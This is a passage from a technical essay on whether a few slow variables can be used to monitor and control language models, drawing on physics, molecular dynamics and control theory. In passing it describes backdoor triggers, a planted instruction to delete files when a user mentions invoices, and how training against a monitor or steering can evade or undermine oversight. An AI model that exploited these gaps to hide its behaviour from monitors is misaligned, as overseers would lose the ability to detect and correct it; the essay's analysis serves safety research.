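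With *b* = 10, the memory fades in about 0.1 units of time. Since *u* hardly changes in that time, the integral is close to *u*²/*b*, the same value that adiabatic elimination gave. With *a* = *b* = 1, the memory lasts about as long as *u* takes to change, so this approximation doesn't hold. But an overseer who kept a record of *u* could still work out *s* without observing it, once the effect of the starting value had died away.

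The Mori–Zwanzig formalism extends this to systems of any size. It splits the rate of change of the chosen variables into a term that depends on their present values, a memory term and a noise term. *Introducing Memory in Coarse-Grained Molecular Simulations* illustrates this with a heavy particle in a fluid. The equation for the particle omits the individual fluid molecules but includes their effects as friction and random impacts.

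Even a small memory term can be necessary for accurate predictions. Price and Stinis (2017) show this in *Renormalized Reduced Order Models with Memory for Long Time Prediction*, using the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water. They kept the long waves and left out the short ones, although activity passes back and forth between the two. The memory term was very small, but the predictions for the long waves were inaccurate without it. Models that included it were unstable until Price and Stinis adjusted the strength of each memory term to match the full system. They think anyone who builds a reduced model has to approximate the memory or give a convincing argument for ignoring it.

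The noise term is harder to handle. Widder and Schilling (2026) point out in *Generalised Langevin Dynamics* that it contains the full complexity of the original system, since computing it requires the complete starting state. The exact equation is therefore no simpler than the equations it replaces. Modellers usually substitute random numbers with suitable statistics and hope that the discarded variables fluctuate quickly enough to justify this. For Mori's version of the equation, with the usual bell-curve noise, Widder and Schilling show that the result only reproduces the statistics the modeller put in.

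For a language model, it could be dangerous to treat the omitted variables as random noise. If an attacker has trained the model to misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase, and the chosen variables don't reflect the phrase, its effect falls into the noise term even though it isn't random.

Widder and Schilling also object to the word "memory", because the term it names measures how strongly the kept and discarded variables affect each other. It disappears if the kept variables evolve independently of the rest. They also found it hard to define "slow" in a way that separates slow variables from fast ones. Their closest definition yields variables that don't interact with the others at all, and few variables people care about are that isolated.

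### Testing a variable in molecular dynamics

A protein can have tens of thousands of atoms, and its important changes of shape take from milliseconds to hours, but simulations can easily cover only a few hundred nanoseconds. To save time, researchers often push the simulated protein along a collective variable that they think describes the change. If they choose the wrong variable, the real barrier lies in some other direction and the pushing achieves nothing. Ma and Li (2024), in *Reaction Coordinates are Optimal Channels of Energy Flow*, call it "an extraordinarily bold hypothesis" that a few suitable variables exist in a protein.

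The field therefore has a strict test based on the *committor*, the probability that a protein starting from a given arrangement of its atoms will reach its new shape before its old one. To estimate it, a researcher runs 50 to 100 simulations from that arrangement, each with random starting velocities appropriate to the temperature, and stops each run when the protein reaches either shape. The fraction of runs that reach the new shape first is the estimate. The committor is 0 in the old shape, 1 in the new one, and one half where the protein is equally likely to reach either shape first.

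To test whether a variable is sufficient, the researcher collects many arrangements that share the value thought to mark this halfway point but differ in other ways. If the variable is sufficient, each arrangement's committor, its probability of reaching the new shape first, should be close to one half. If something else matters, the committors will spread out or pile up near 0 and 1. The researcher has to look at the distribution of committors as well as their average, because a mixture of 0s and 1s can also average one half.

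Some of the spread in the committor estimates is due to chance, as *Solvent reaction coordinate for an SN2 reaction* (2020) explains. With 20 runs per arrangement, the estimates would have a standard deviation of about 0.11 even if every true committor were one half. *The Role of Concentration in Determining NaCl Nucleation Mechanism* (2026) used 20 runs from each of 100 arrangements to study how salt crystals start to form in water. Its candidate variable passed the test at all three concentrations, with committor estimates that peaked near one half.

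The test can be very sensitive. *Accelerating Molecular Dynamics through Informed Resetting* (2024) applied it to a simple model with two valleys separated by a barrier, running 100 simulations from each of 1,000 starting points. The correct coordinate gave a single peak at one half. A coordinate rotated by just 3° gave two peaks, near 0 and 1, because it assigned the same value to points on the barrier and points already in a valley. Two directions 3° apart have a cosine similarity of 0.9986, and most people who compare directions in neural networks would call them the same. Other systems may tolerate larger errors, but this example shows that a coordinate can fail the test even when it is almost perfectly aligned with the correct one.

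Intuition is also a poor guide to which variables matter. Chemists define two shapes of a small molecule, alanine dipeptide, by a pair of angles called φ and ψ. But in a vacuum, the committor (the probability that the molecule reaches one shape before the other) depends on φ and a different angle, θ₁, not on ψ. For a related change of shape in water, no set of angles within the molecule was enough. In 2005, Ma and Dinner used a neural network and an automated search to find the missing variable, the combined twisting force from all the surrounding water molecules. In a language model, too, the direction that best separates harmful outputs from harmless ones may not be the one that determines which kind the model produces.

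According to *A Machine-Learned Symbolic Committor for a Chemical Reaction*, the positions of all the atoms determine the committor only if velocities settle quickly compared with the time it takes to cross the barrier. In many chemical reactions the crossing is too fast for that, so two molecules with identical atomic positions can have different chances of reacting because their atoms are moving differently. A single reading of a network's activations could be incomplete in the same way if it matters whether they are rising or falling.

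The committor test applies fairly directly to language models because they usually sample each token from a probability distribution. A researcher could collect many conversations with the same reading along a direction, sample continuations of each, and compare how often the model does something harmful across conversations.

### What could be slow in a language model?

A single forward pass, the computation that produces one token, has no slow dynamics. The activations go through each layer once, in a fixed order, and each layer has different parameters. Even a feature that passes through many layers unchanged isn't a slow variable in Haken's sense, because the other features have no time to settle to values determined by it.

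The slow variables would have to change over a longer time scale, such as training, a conversation or a long text. These all advance in steps instead of continuously, but *Discrete Dynamics of Complex Systems* extends the slaving principle to systems that change in steps.

Training is the most natural place to look for a few slow variables in AI models. Each step uses a random batch of data, so individual updates fluctuate widely, while the overall direction of learning changes more gradually. Networks also sometimes acquire an ability abruptly, somewhat as a laser's light changes abruptly at its critical power. Researchers have measured some of these dynamics directly.

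A model's tone or apparent character might change slowly, over dozens of turns in a conversation, even though its wording changes with every reply. Some features may also persist from token to token, such as the language of a text or the model's role as a villain. A variable that keeps 99% of any deviation from its average at each token would take about 69 tokens to lose half of it, whereas one that keeps only 50% would lose 99.9% in ten tokens.

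A feature can last a long time without governing other features. A transformer computes its activations for each new token from the text so far, partly by reusing stored results for earlier tokens, so a feature may persist only because the evidence for it is still in the text. For example, the name of a report's author stays available throughout the report but probably has little effect on most of it. To show that a lasting feature governs the others, a researcher would have to disturb the others and check that they return to values that depend on the lasting feature.

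There might be circular causality too. Once a model writes a sarcastic reply, that reply stays in its context and could make the next one more sarcastic. The slow variable would then be a property of the model and the text together, and deleting the reply might change that variable more than any change to the activations would.

Memory is a bigger problem, because a transformer can attend to any token in its context, however far back, whereas the influence of the past in the toy equation fades at a steady rate. For example, a document might contain a hidden instruction to delete some files when the user mentions invoices. The instruction could have no visible effect for 10,000 tokens, until the user mentions invoices. An overseer who tracked only the current value of some slow variable might get no warning.

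### Why a network might have such variables, and why it might not

Wentworth, who repaired the good regulator theorem, also proposed the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. It starts from the observation that most details of a physical system make no difference to things far away. Someone across the room from a tank of gas may be affected by its temperature, but not by the position of one molecule. The hypothesis is that a small summary usually captures everything that matters at a distance, that people's everyday concepts are mostly such summaries, and that very different learning systems will arrive at roughly the same ones.

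If this is right, a network trained to predict text about the world should contain variables for many of the things people have words for. That would help an overseer tell whether a model is thinking about explosives, but it is less clear that it would help them tell whether the model is being deceptive. The hypothesis mainly concerns what a network learns about the world, and the variables that describe something in the world, such as a tank of gas, needn't be the ones that drive the network's own behaviour. "Deceptive" might also cover several processes that have little in common inside the model.

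In renormalisation, physicists average over the smallest details of a system, rescale what is left, and repeat. Most of the quantities that describe these details shrink with each round, so after many rounds only a few still matter.

Sums of random numbers are a simple example. Adding two independent copies of a random quantity with an average of zero and dividing the sum by √2 leaves the variance unchanged, but reduces the skewness, which measures how lopsided the distribution is, by a factor of √2. After ten rounds, which combine 1,024 copies, the skewness is 32 times smaller. If their tails are not too heavy, distributions that began with quite different shapes end up as nearly the same bell curve, and only the variance still distinguishes them.

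Unlike copies of a random number, the parts of a trained network are neither independent nor interchangeable, so there is less reason to expect most of their details to average out when a large network combines their effects. In the parity example, where one feature out of ten could turn a safe state into a dangerous one, averaging destroys the information the overseer needs. And a property that appears in every large network regardless of its details can't distinguish safe networks from unsafe ones.

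One objection is that some systems are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that the quickest way to find out what they will do after a million steps is to run them for a million steps. People who make this objection often compare advanced AI to an ecosystem. We can calculate the orbit of each planet in the solar system because there are few of them, and we can average over the molecules in a gas because there are so many. An ecosystem has too many parts to track individually, and they differ too much to average. One invading species can change the whole system. If an AI agent and its environment are like this, no reading of the agent's activations will reliably predict what it does in a new situation. Simple models of the agent might still make robust predictions, but only about a narrow range of questions.

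This is a good argument against expecting to forecast a model's every action, but a weaker one against oversight. A thermostat keeps a room warm without forecasting the weather. Haken noted that even a few order parameters can behave chaotically. If an error in a reading doubled with every turn of a conversation, an error of 0.001 would exceed 1 after ten turns. A forecast made at the start would be useless by that point, but an overseer who took a new reading every turn might still do well.

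The objection is much stronger when the harm lies in a detail. An agent that manages a company's payments might behave normally in general but send one transfer to the wrong account. An overseer would learn little about that transfer from a variable that summarises the agent's overall state. Requiring a person's approval for payments to new accounts would be safer.

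## Can a few variables be estimated and controlled without a model of the rest?

Control engineers often manage systems with thousands of variables through a few sensors and motors. They start by asking which parts of the system their inputs can move and which parts they can infer from their sensors, whereas Haken started by looking for slow variables. A system is *controllable* if some input can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. It is *observable* if the sensor readings over some period are enough to work out its whole state.

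Suppose a house has a heater in the kitchen, a thermometer in the hall and a sealed attic. The heater can't warm the attic and the attic doesn't affect the thermometer, so a model of how the thermometer responds to the heater can leave out the attic. If a little heat leaks into the attic and back out, leaving the attic out causes a small error. Engineers have a method for finding parts like this attic and calculating the error from leaving them out.

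### Dropping the weakest states

*Balanced truncation* applies to linear systems, in which doubling an input doubles the response and the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each. It ranks combinations of state variables by how strongly inputs move them and how clearly they show up in the outputs. *On the balanced truncation error bound and sign parameters from arrowhead realizations* (2020) explains that the engineer first changes coordinates so that the states that are hard to reach are also hard to observe. Each new coordinate usually mixes many of the original variables.

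Each coordinate also has a *Hankel singular value*, which is the size of the output that follows once an input of size 1 has pushed the system as far as possible along that coordinate and stopped. Size here means the square root of a signal's total energy.

For example, suppose an input of size 1 can push state A as far as 10 but state B only as far as 1. The output shows all of B but only a hundredth of A, and the two states fade at the same rate. Then A's Hankel singular value is a tenth of B's, because 10 × 0.01 is a tenth of 1 × 1. Keeping the state that varies most would mean keeping A and dropping B, which is the wrong choice for predicting the output.

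The engineer keeps the *r* coordinates with the largest values, σ₁ to σᵣ, and drops the rest. If the full system and the reduced one both start at rest and receive the same input *u*, their outputs *y* and *ŷ* satisfy

$$\|y-\hat y\| \le 2\,(\sigma_{r+1}+\dots+\sigma_n)\,\|u\|.$$

The error is therefore at most twice the sum of the dropped values, multiplied by the size of the input. *Model Reduction of Linear Dynamical Systems via Balancing for Bayesian Inference* (2021) also uses this result. If the values are 10, 5, 0.1 and 0.05, keeping two coordinates leaves an error of at most 2 × (0.1 + 0.05) = 0.3 for an input of size 1. Keeping only one would raise the limit to 10.3. An engineer can also start from the largest tolerable error, as *A Balanced Truncation Primer* suggests, and work out how many coordinates to keep. In this example, a tolerance of 0.1 would require three.

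This guarantee is stronger than those of most data summaries because it covers every possible input, not just typical ones. But it applies only to the outputs the engineer chose. If the chosen output were a chatbot's helpfulness, the method could drop a state that mattered a great deal for safety. The basic method also requires a stable system, meaning one that settles down when left alone.

Some neural networks contain linear systems of this kind. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025) uses balanced truncation to shrink such networks during training. A transformer has no such linear system to reduce.

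### Estimating one quantity from a few sensors

An overseer may want to know only one thing about a system. The system is *functionally observable* for a target if the sensor readings determine that target, whether or not they determine anything else. Consider a network of four variables with a sensor on *a* and *b* as the target:

$$\frac{da}{dt}=-a+b,\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=-b+c+d,\qquad \frac{dc}{dt}=-c,\qquad \frac{dd}{dt}=-d.$$

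Rearranging the first equation gives *b* = *a* + *da*/*dt*. If the sensor reads 2 and the reading is rising at a rate of 3, then *b* is 5. The overseer can find this target without knowing *c* or *d*, or even their equations. If *b* is falling at a rate of 1, the second equation gives *c* + *d* = 4. But *c* and *d* affect *b* only through their sum and fade at the same rate, so the overseer can't tell from any record of *a*, however long, whether they are 4 and 0 or 1 and 3.

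In general, write the system as *dx*/*dt* = *Ax*, the readings as *y* = *Cx* and the target as *z* = *Fx*, where *A*, *C* and *F* are matrices. The readings reveal *Cx*, their rate of change reveals *CAx*, the rate of change of that reveals *CA*²*x*, and so on. The target can be worked out exactly when the rows of *F* are combinations of the rows of these matrices:

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{bmatrix}\mathcal O\\F\end{bmatrix}=\operatorname{rank}(\mathcal O),\qquad \mathcal O=\begin{bmatrix}C\\CA\\ \vdots\\CA^{n-1}\end{bmatrix}.$$

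The rank of a matrix is the number of independent rows it has, so the condition means that adding the target to the list does not increase that number. Known inputs make no difference, because one can subtract their effects.

Calculating rates of change from noisy readings magnifies the noise. Engineers therefore use an *observer*, a simulation that runs alongside the system and adjusts its estimates whenever its predicted readings differ from the real ones. An ordinary observer estimates every variable that has no sensor. *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (Montanari, Duan et al., 2022) shows how to design a smaller observer that estimates only the target variables and any others needed to estimate them.

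In one of their examples, a network has ten variables and sensors on two of them. An ordinary observer has to track the other eight, but an observer for a single target needs only two variables. That number depends heavily on the sensors and connections, rising to seven without one of the sensors and to five with extra connections.

In real networks, estimating only a few variables can require far fewer sensors than estimating all of them. In the metabolic networks that Montanari and colleagues analysed, reconstructing the whole state would require sensors on 8–16% of the variables. If only 1% of the substances were targets, sensors on 0.17–0.24% would be enough. These figures come from a test based only on which variables affect which. The main requirement is that every target has a path of influence to some sensor, and the results hold for almost all connection strengths.

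They also used small observers to detect a falsified sensor in a simulated power grid with 118 nodes. The attacker replaced one sensor's readings with a copy of those from a neighbouring node. Each observer used half of the available sensors to estimate what the attacked sensor should have shown, and the mismatch became reliable evidence of an attack after about a quarter of a second. An overseer of an AI model could similarly check one reading against others that should agree with it.

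But Montanari and colleagues designed their observers from the matrix *A*, which describes the whole network. The finished observer runs without a model of most of the system, but they needed one to know what they could leave out. If a disturbance pushed the power grid towards a different equilibrium, they would also need to design a new observer.

### Driving a few targets

*Target control* means bringing chosen variables to chosen values without caring where the others end up. If *B* describes how the inputs enter the system, one can do this for every combination of target values exactly when

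$$\operatorname{rank}\,[FB,\;FAB,\;FA^2B,\;\dots,\;FA^{n-1}B]=\text{number of targets}.$$

The terms describe which variables an input affects directly, which variables those affect in turn, and so on. The condition fails when the input cannot move the targets independently. Suppose an input drives *x*₁, and *x*₁ drives two other variables, with *dx*₂/*dt* = *x*₁ and *dx*₃/*dt* = 2*x*₁. If both start at zero, *x*₃ is always twice *x*₂, so no input can bring both to 10. The same input can bring *x*₁ and *x*₂ to any pair of values, because it affects *x*₁ directly and *x*₂ only through *x*₁.

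Gao, Liu and colleagues (2014) turned this into a rule in *Target control of complex networks*. In a network without loops, one input can control a set of targets if the path from the input to each target has a different length. In one of their networks, controlling all seven nodes requires three inputs, but a single input can control five of them.

However, a target set that is controllable in theory with fewer inputs may require signals too strong for anyone to want to use. When Gao and colleagues moved every node from 0 to 10 with three inputs, the input signals never exceeded about 6. When they moved only the five target nodes with one input, the signals reached the hundreds, and the nodes went far beyond 10 before ending there. The two nodes outside the target set ended at other values.

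According to *Optimizing target nodes selection for the control energy of directed complex networks*, Klickstein and colleagues showed that the energy needed to control a network grows exponentially with the number of targets. This favours an overseer who wants to control only one or two quantities.

The rank condition guarantees only that an overseer can plan an input in advance that brings the target to chosen values at a set time, and an unexpected disturbance could spoil that plan. Feedback, which adjusts the input as the system changes, is much safer, but it requires the target to depend only on parts of the state that the inputs can reach. Montanari, Duan and Motter (2024) derive this stricter condition in *Duality between controllability and observability for target control and estimation in networks*.

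They also show that the controller needs an estimate of only the control signal, not the whole state, and that engineers can design the estimator and the controller separately. The first result resembles the earlier point about Ashby's law, that an overseer has to distinguish only the states that require different responses.

Even so, Montanari and colleagues warn that stabilising the target may leave other variables unstable. In the simplest case, an unstable variable has no connection to the target. The target then stays exactly at the value the overseer wants while the other variable grows without limit, and the overseer can't detect this from the target's readings.

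### Calming the flow behind a plate

Ahuja and Rowley (2010), in *Feedback control of unstable steady states of flow past a flat plate*, applied these ideas to a simulated fluid. Slow flow past a flat plate is steady when the plate is tilted at a small angle to the flow. Above about 27°, the wake sheds vortices repeatedly, which makes the lift on the plate fluctuate. At 35°, the angle they studied, a steady flow is still possible in principle, but even a tiny disturbance destroys it.

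Ahuja and Rowley wanted to keep a simulated flow around a plate steady by applying a force near the plate's front edge, based on measurements from only two velocity sensors in the wake. The simulation used 312,500 grid points, with 250 × 250 on each of five nested squares.

Ahuja and Rowley first described the flow near the steady state as a sum of *modes*, patterns that each have a strength given by a single number. Only two modes grew when left alone, and all the others died away. This resembles Haken's description of a system just past a critical point, where a few unstable patterns dominate. They kept the two growing modes exactly and used an approximate form of balanced truncation to choose a few of the others.

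A controller built on 12 modes stopped the vortices when it had access to the entire flow, and so did one built on only the two growing modes. Estimating the state of the flow from two sensors was harder, and the observer for that used 22 modes. With this observer, the controller again stopped the vortices and kept the flow very close to the steady state.

Much of the difference comes from the sensors. Four patterns captured about 85% of the energy in the part of the flow that died away, which was enough for control. But the flow had little energy where the sensors were, so it took 20 patterns to describe what they measured. An overseer of an AI model could likewise need many more numbers to estimate the right variable than to act on it.

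Feedback can work with a model that would be useless for long forecasts. Once the vortices were strong, the reduced model's predictions matched the full simulation for only about one cycle of shedding, but by then the controller had already suppressed most of the instability.

This was a simulation at one flow speed and one angle, and Ahuja and Rowley point out that nobody could apply the force or build the sensors in the form they used. They also needed many runs of the full simulation to find the 22 modes.

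### Spillover

A controller designed on a few modes still acts on the whole system. *Spillover* is the harm caused by the modes left out of the design. One form, *observation spillover*, occurs when the omitted modes affect the sensors, so that the controller reacts to them as if they were the modes it was designed for. *Finite-dimensional output stabilization for a class of linear distributed parameter systems* (Grüne and Meurer, 2021) singles out observation spillover as a possible source of instability.

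For example, suppose a system has a slow variable *x* that grows when left alone and a fast variable *f* that dies away:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x+u,\qquad \frac{df}{dt}=-5f+2u.$$

An engineer who knows only about *x* chooses the control *u* = −2*x*, which gives *dx*/*dt* = −*x*. The slow variable now dies away, and *f* does too. But suppose the sensor actually reads *x* + 2*f*. The control is then −2(*x* + 2*f*), and the equations become

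$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-x-4f,\qquad \frac{df}{dt}=-4x-13f.$$

If *x* is 1, *f* quickly settles near −4/13. That pushes *x* towards −4 × (−4/13), or about 1.23, which is larger than its starting value. The disturbance grows with each trip around the loop, so the system is unstable. The fast variable was harmless on its own, and the controller would have worked if the sensor had not picked it up.

If *f* responded half as strongly to the control and showed up half as strongly in the sensor, a disturbance of 1 would come back as 4/7 and the system would be stable. Grüne and Meurer use a version of this test, called a small-gain condition, to calculate how many slow modes a design must include.

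Spillover can also undermine a guarantee without making the system unstable. Selivanov and Fridman (2023), in *Improved residual mode separation for finite-dimensional control of PDEs*, studied a metre-long aluminium beam with hinged ends and a small electrical actuator. A beam can vibrate in infinitely many modes, but engineers often design for only the first few. They aimed to limit the *gain*, the largest possible ratio of the size of the beam's response, including the control effort, to the size of the disturbance that shakes it.

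A controller designed on five modes appeared to limit the gain to about 6.97. When Selivanov and Fridman added the sixth mode to the calculation without changing the controller, the guarantee no longer held, because the controller disturbed the sixth mode and the first calculation had left out that effect.

They remedy this by treating the control signal as a disturbance to every mode that the design leaves out. They calculate how strongly the control could excite each of these modes in the worst case, add up the results, and include the total in the design as a penalty on using the control. The resulting controller acts more gently, and the guarantee covers the whole beam.

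With eight modes, this method guarantees a gain of at most about 20.2, compared with a limit of about 380 without control. Ignoring the remaining modes would have given a false limit of 7.16. Adding more modes never makes the guarantee worse, but it levels off at about 18.

The remedy requires some knowledge of the omitted modes, though the controller doesn't have to track them. Selivanov and Fridman know the frequency and damping of every mode from the equation for the beam. Their method would fail without damping, because infinitely many modes would keep vibrating.

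*Output-Feedback Control of the Semilinear Heat Equation via the L² Residue Separation* (Selivanov and Fridman, 2025) explains when a controller can safely ignore the modes it does not control. If the system is linear, the omitted modes die away by themselves, and the controller can measure the modes it needs directly, then stabilising those modes stabilises the whole system. This can fail if the sensor also picks up the omitted modes or if the modes interact non-linearly. The paper extends the remedy to heat flow with an unknown non-linear part, provided the engineer knows a limit on how strongly that part can respond to a change in temperature.

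### What fails for a language model

A language model isn't linear. A linear system can approximate a non-linear one near a particular state, which is how Ahuja and Rowley treated the flow around the plate. They built their approximation around a steady flow, but a language model has no comparable steady state. Its activations move to a different region with each prompt, so an approximation that works for a question about cooking may not work for a request to edit code.

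A limit on the non-linear part could be far too loose to help in a deep network. If each of 50 layers could magnify a change by a factor of at most 1.5, the only safe limit for the whole network would be 1.5⁵⁰, or more than 600 million. The real effect is usually much smaller, but a guarantee has to be based on the limit.

The dynamics of a model in use are only partly known. Developers have every parameter of their own models, but a model also responds to users, documents and software tools, and nobody has equations for those. The theorems also assume that the target is known. An engineer can write down a matrix *F* that picks out the temperature of a room, but nobody has a formula that picks out deception from a model's activations. Researchers have to estimate a direction from examples, and if that direction is wrong, even a perfect observer will estimate the wrong variable.

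An overseer without these equations can still use the idea behind the remedy for spillover. Steering a model can impair abilities that nobody meant to change, so the overseer can measure those side effects and weigh them against the benefits of steering. That is a reason to use the mildest intervention that works, but measurements on a sample of prompts don't guarantee how the model will behave on others.

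The methods also differ in what they assume about disturbances. Ahuja and Rowley's observer treats its errors as random noise with fixed statistics, so an opponent who chose the errors deliberately could mislead it. The guarantee for the beam is stronger because it covers the worst disturbance of a given size, including one chosen by someone who knows exactly how the controller works. But the size of a disturbance is a poor measure of the threat to a language model, since changing a few words of a prompt can completely change the model's behaviour.

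No design of this kind allows for a system that changes in response to being controlled. The beam keeps the same modes after an engineer attaches an actuator, but training a model against a monitor can change the activations that the monitor reads. The matrices used in the original design would then no longer describe the model.

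## Do a few numbers describe how a network changes during training?

Unlike control engineers, who often have to estimate the equations of the system they manage, developers who train a neural network already know its equations, because they chose the rule that changes its parameters. Simon and colleagues point out that developers can also record every parameter at every step. But a network has very many parameters, and they all affect one another. An overseer would like to find a few order parameters whose equations don't include the individual parameters. In some simple models, such equations are exact.

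### A student and a teacher

Suppose a *teacher* network with fixed weights labels random inputs, and a *student* network learns to reproduce the labels. In the simplest version, an input **x** is a list of *N* independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The teacher's label is **v** · **x**, where **v** is a vector of weights with length 1, and the student's guess is **w** · **x**. After each new example, the student's weights take a small step that reduces its error on that example:

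$$\mathbf w \;\leftarrow\; \mathbf w-\frac{\eta}{N}\,(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf x-\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf x)\,\mathbf x.$$

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. Two order parameters describe the student's progress. One is its overlap with the teacher, *R* = **w** · **v**, and the other is its own squared length, *Q* = **w** · **w**. If *N* examples count as one unit of time and *N* is very large, they follow

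$$\frac{dR}{dt}=\eta(1-R),\qquad \frac{dQ}{dt}=2\eta(R-Q)+\eta^2(1-2R+Q).$$

The first equation follows because each step changes *R* by −η/*N* times the product of the student's error, (**w** − **v**) · **x**, and the teacher's label, **v** · **x**. This product averages (**w** − **v**) · **v**, which is *R* − 1, because the coordinates of **x** are independent. Over *N* steps, the factors of *N* cancel. The same argument gives the first term for *Q*, and the last term is the squared length of the steps.

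Neither equation contains an individual weight. The student's average squared error is *E* = 1 − 2*R* + *Q*, and combining the equations gives

$$\frac{dE}{dt}=-\eta(2-\eta)E.$$

If the student starts with all its weights at zero and η = 1, its error falls from 1 to 0.37 after *N* examples and to 0.007 after 5*N*. With η = 3, the error grows instead. A student with a million weights would match these predictions very closely, because random fluctuations matter less as *N* grows. Two students with the same *R* and *Q* could differ in almost every weight and still have the same error now and the same expected error later, so these two numbers are enough to predict the error.

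If the networks have hidden units, each pair of units has an overlap. A student and a teacher with three hidden units each and fixed output weights require nine overlaps between student and teacher and six within the student. Simon and colleagues include such models in their collection of simplified networks.

The calculation depends on the inputs having no structure. If some coordinates vary more than others, the equation for *R* contains a new overlap that weights each coordinate by its variance. The equation for that overlap contains another, weighted by the variance squared, and so on. The equations form a closed set only when there are separate overlaps for each distinct variance, and natural data has a great many distinct variances. The calculation also requires knowing the teacher, and nobody has a **v** for good behaviour to compare a language model with.

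Even with a known teacher, the overlaps may hardly change while the student learns. Simon and colleagues show this with a student of 200 neurons and a teacher of three. When they multiplied the student's output by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the teacher's three directions. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights barely moved, but the loss still fell because many tiny changes added up. They cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training a finished model further on a smaller dataset) is close to this second case. So a developer who measured how far the weights moved might see little change even during emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples makes a model broadly harmful. Researchers have found activation directions related to emergent misalignment.

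### Many networks, one path

Researchers can compare the predictions of two networks with different designs, though comparing their parameters makes little sense. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2023) studies networks trained in 2,296 configurations to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten categories. The networks included simple fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers, with 0.3 million to 44 million parameters. They also differed in training algorithm, settings and random starting weights. Saving each network at about 70 points during training gave 151,407 snapshots.

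Each snapshot assigns ten probabilities to each of the 50,000 training images. The ten must add up to one, so each snapshot has 450,000 free numbers. To compare two snapshots on one image, Mao and colleagues multiplied their two probabilities for each category, took the square root of each product, and added up the roots. The sum is 1 if the snapshots agree completely and less otherwise. The distance between the snapshots is the negative logarithm of this sum, averaged over all the images.

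They then looked for a few coordinates that would preserve these distances. Three coordinates captured 76% of the "stress", a measure similar to the share of variance explained, and 50 captured 98%. For 792 snapshots of networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, three coordinates captured 84% and 50 captured 96%.

Different networks also followed surprisingly similar paths. Architecture affected the path most, and the details of the training algorithm had little effect. A larger network followed much the same path as a smaller one of similar design but moved further along it with each update. Networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the usual path once they trained on the correct ones.

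This is good evidence that training is far more regular than the number of parameters suggests, but weaker evidence that the path contains the information an overseer needs. Networks that end up in nearly the same place on the training images can differ considerably on new ones. The median fully connected network misclassified 1.5% of the training images and 39.7% of the test images, compared with 0.0% and 9.6% for the large residual networks. On test images, three coordinates captured only 63% of the stress. The distance is also an average over all the images, so it can hide rare differences, as the loss can.

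Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, ask why the paths have so few dimensions. The networks can fit random labels, so they are flexible enough to take other paths. Simple linear models trained on the same images covered a similar region of prediction space, which suggests that the cause lies in the task.

For a linear model, they can write down the whole course of training. Let **r** be the list of its errors on the training examples, α the step size, and *K* a matrix that records how similar each pair of inputs is. Then each step of training gives

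$$\mathbf r_{t+1}=(I-\alpha K)\,\mathbf r_t .$$

Each eigenvector of *K* is a pattern across the examples, and training corrects the error along each pattern independently. If a pattern has eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the error along it by 1 − αλ. For photographs, text and sound recordings, the eigenvalues fall steeply from a few large ones to many tiny ones.

For example, let αλ be 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005 for three patterns. After 20 steps, almost none of the error remains along the first pattern, about 36% remains along the second, and about 90% remains along the third. The model has moved far in one direction, some way in another, and hardly at all in the third, so its path looks low-dimensional. Longer training and larger random starting weights both add dimensions to the path.

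The explanation is extended from linear models to deep networks because the two resemble each other, and coordinates computed from the linear models describe the deep networks well but not perfectly. If the explanation is right, the main dimensions of training come from the strongest patterns in the data. That should worry an overseer, because a harmful habit that depends on a rare pattern would probably be in the minor dimensions, where it adds almost nothing to the path the network takes during training.

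### The tiny subspace

Another place to look for a few variables is in the directions the parameters move. The *gradient* is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, and training steps go the opposite way. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples. The *Hessian* is a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

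In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) studied networks that sort images into *k* categories. The loss curved much more sharply in about *k* directions than in all the others. After a short period of training, almost all of the gradient lay in the subspace of those directions, and that subspace changed only slowly. Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested that learning may mostly happen in this subspace, which would have about ten dimensions for a network with ten categories.

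Song, Ahn and Yun tested this directly in *Does SGD really happen in tiny subspaces?* (2025). They first trained networks normally until the gradient lay almost entirely in the sharp directions. From then on, they removed part of every step. When they kept only the part in the sharp directions, the loss stopped falling, even though the networks hadn't finished learning (one still had a training accuracy of only about 53%). When they kept only the rest, a small fraction of each step, the loss fell as fast as in normal training.

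They explain the result with a loss shaped like a steep valley:

$$L=\tfrac12(1000x^2+y^2).$$

Suppose a random batch has knocked the parameters slightly off the valley floor, to *x* = 0.01 and *y* = 1. The gradient is (10, 1), so 99% of its squared length comes from the component across the valley. But the loss is 0.55, and going straight back to the floor lowers it only to 0.5. Removing the other 0.5 requires moving along the valley, the direction that contributes 1% of the squared length. The large component mostly corrects noise. When Song and colleagues removed this noise by using the whole dataset for each step, the gradient quickly left the sharp directions, and it returned when they switched back to random batches.

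The sharp directions still matter for stability. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) replicates the main finding but reports that training without the sharp directions from the start often becomes unstable at larger learning rates. An overseer who wants to know whether a run is about to become unstable should watch them, but they are a poor guide to what the network is learning. Using them for that purpose would be the mistake that balanced truncation avoids, which is keeping the state that varies most even though it hardly affects the output.

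Training can still work in some small subspaces. *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (2021) describes how to train a small image classifier from scratch in 15 dimensions, with results comparable to normal training. But those 15 dimensions came from 30 passes of ordinary training on the same data, so using them to forecast a run would require completing much of it first.

*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) examines how a small change in a network's starting parameters affects its final ones. Training barely alters the change in many directions, and training restricted to those directions fails unless there are thousands of them. Learning is effective with about 300 of the directions in which training shrinks the change, or with about 1,000 of those in which training magnifies it. That is a large reduction, but hundreds of directions are still far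 more than a person could monitor.

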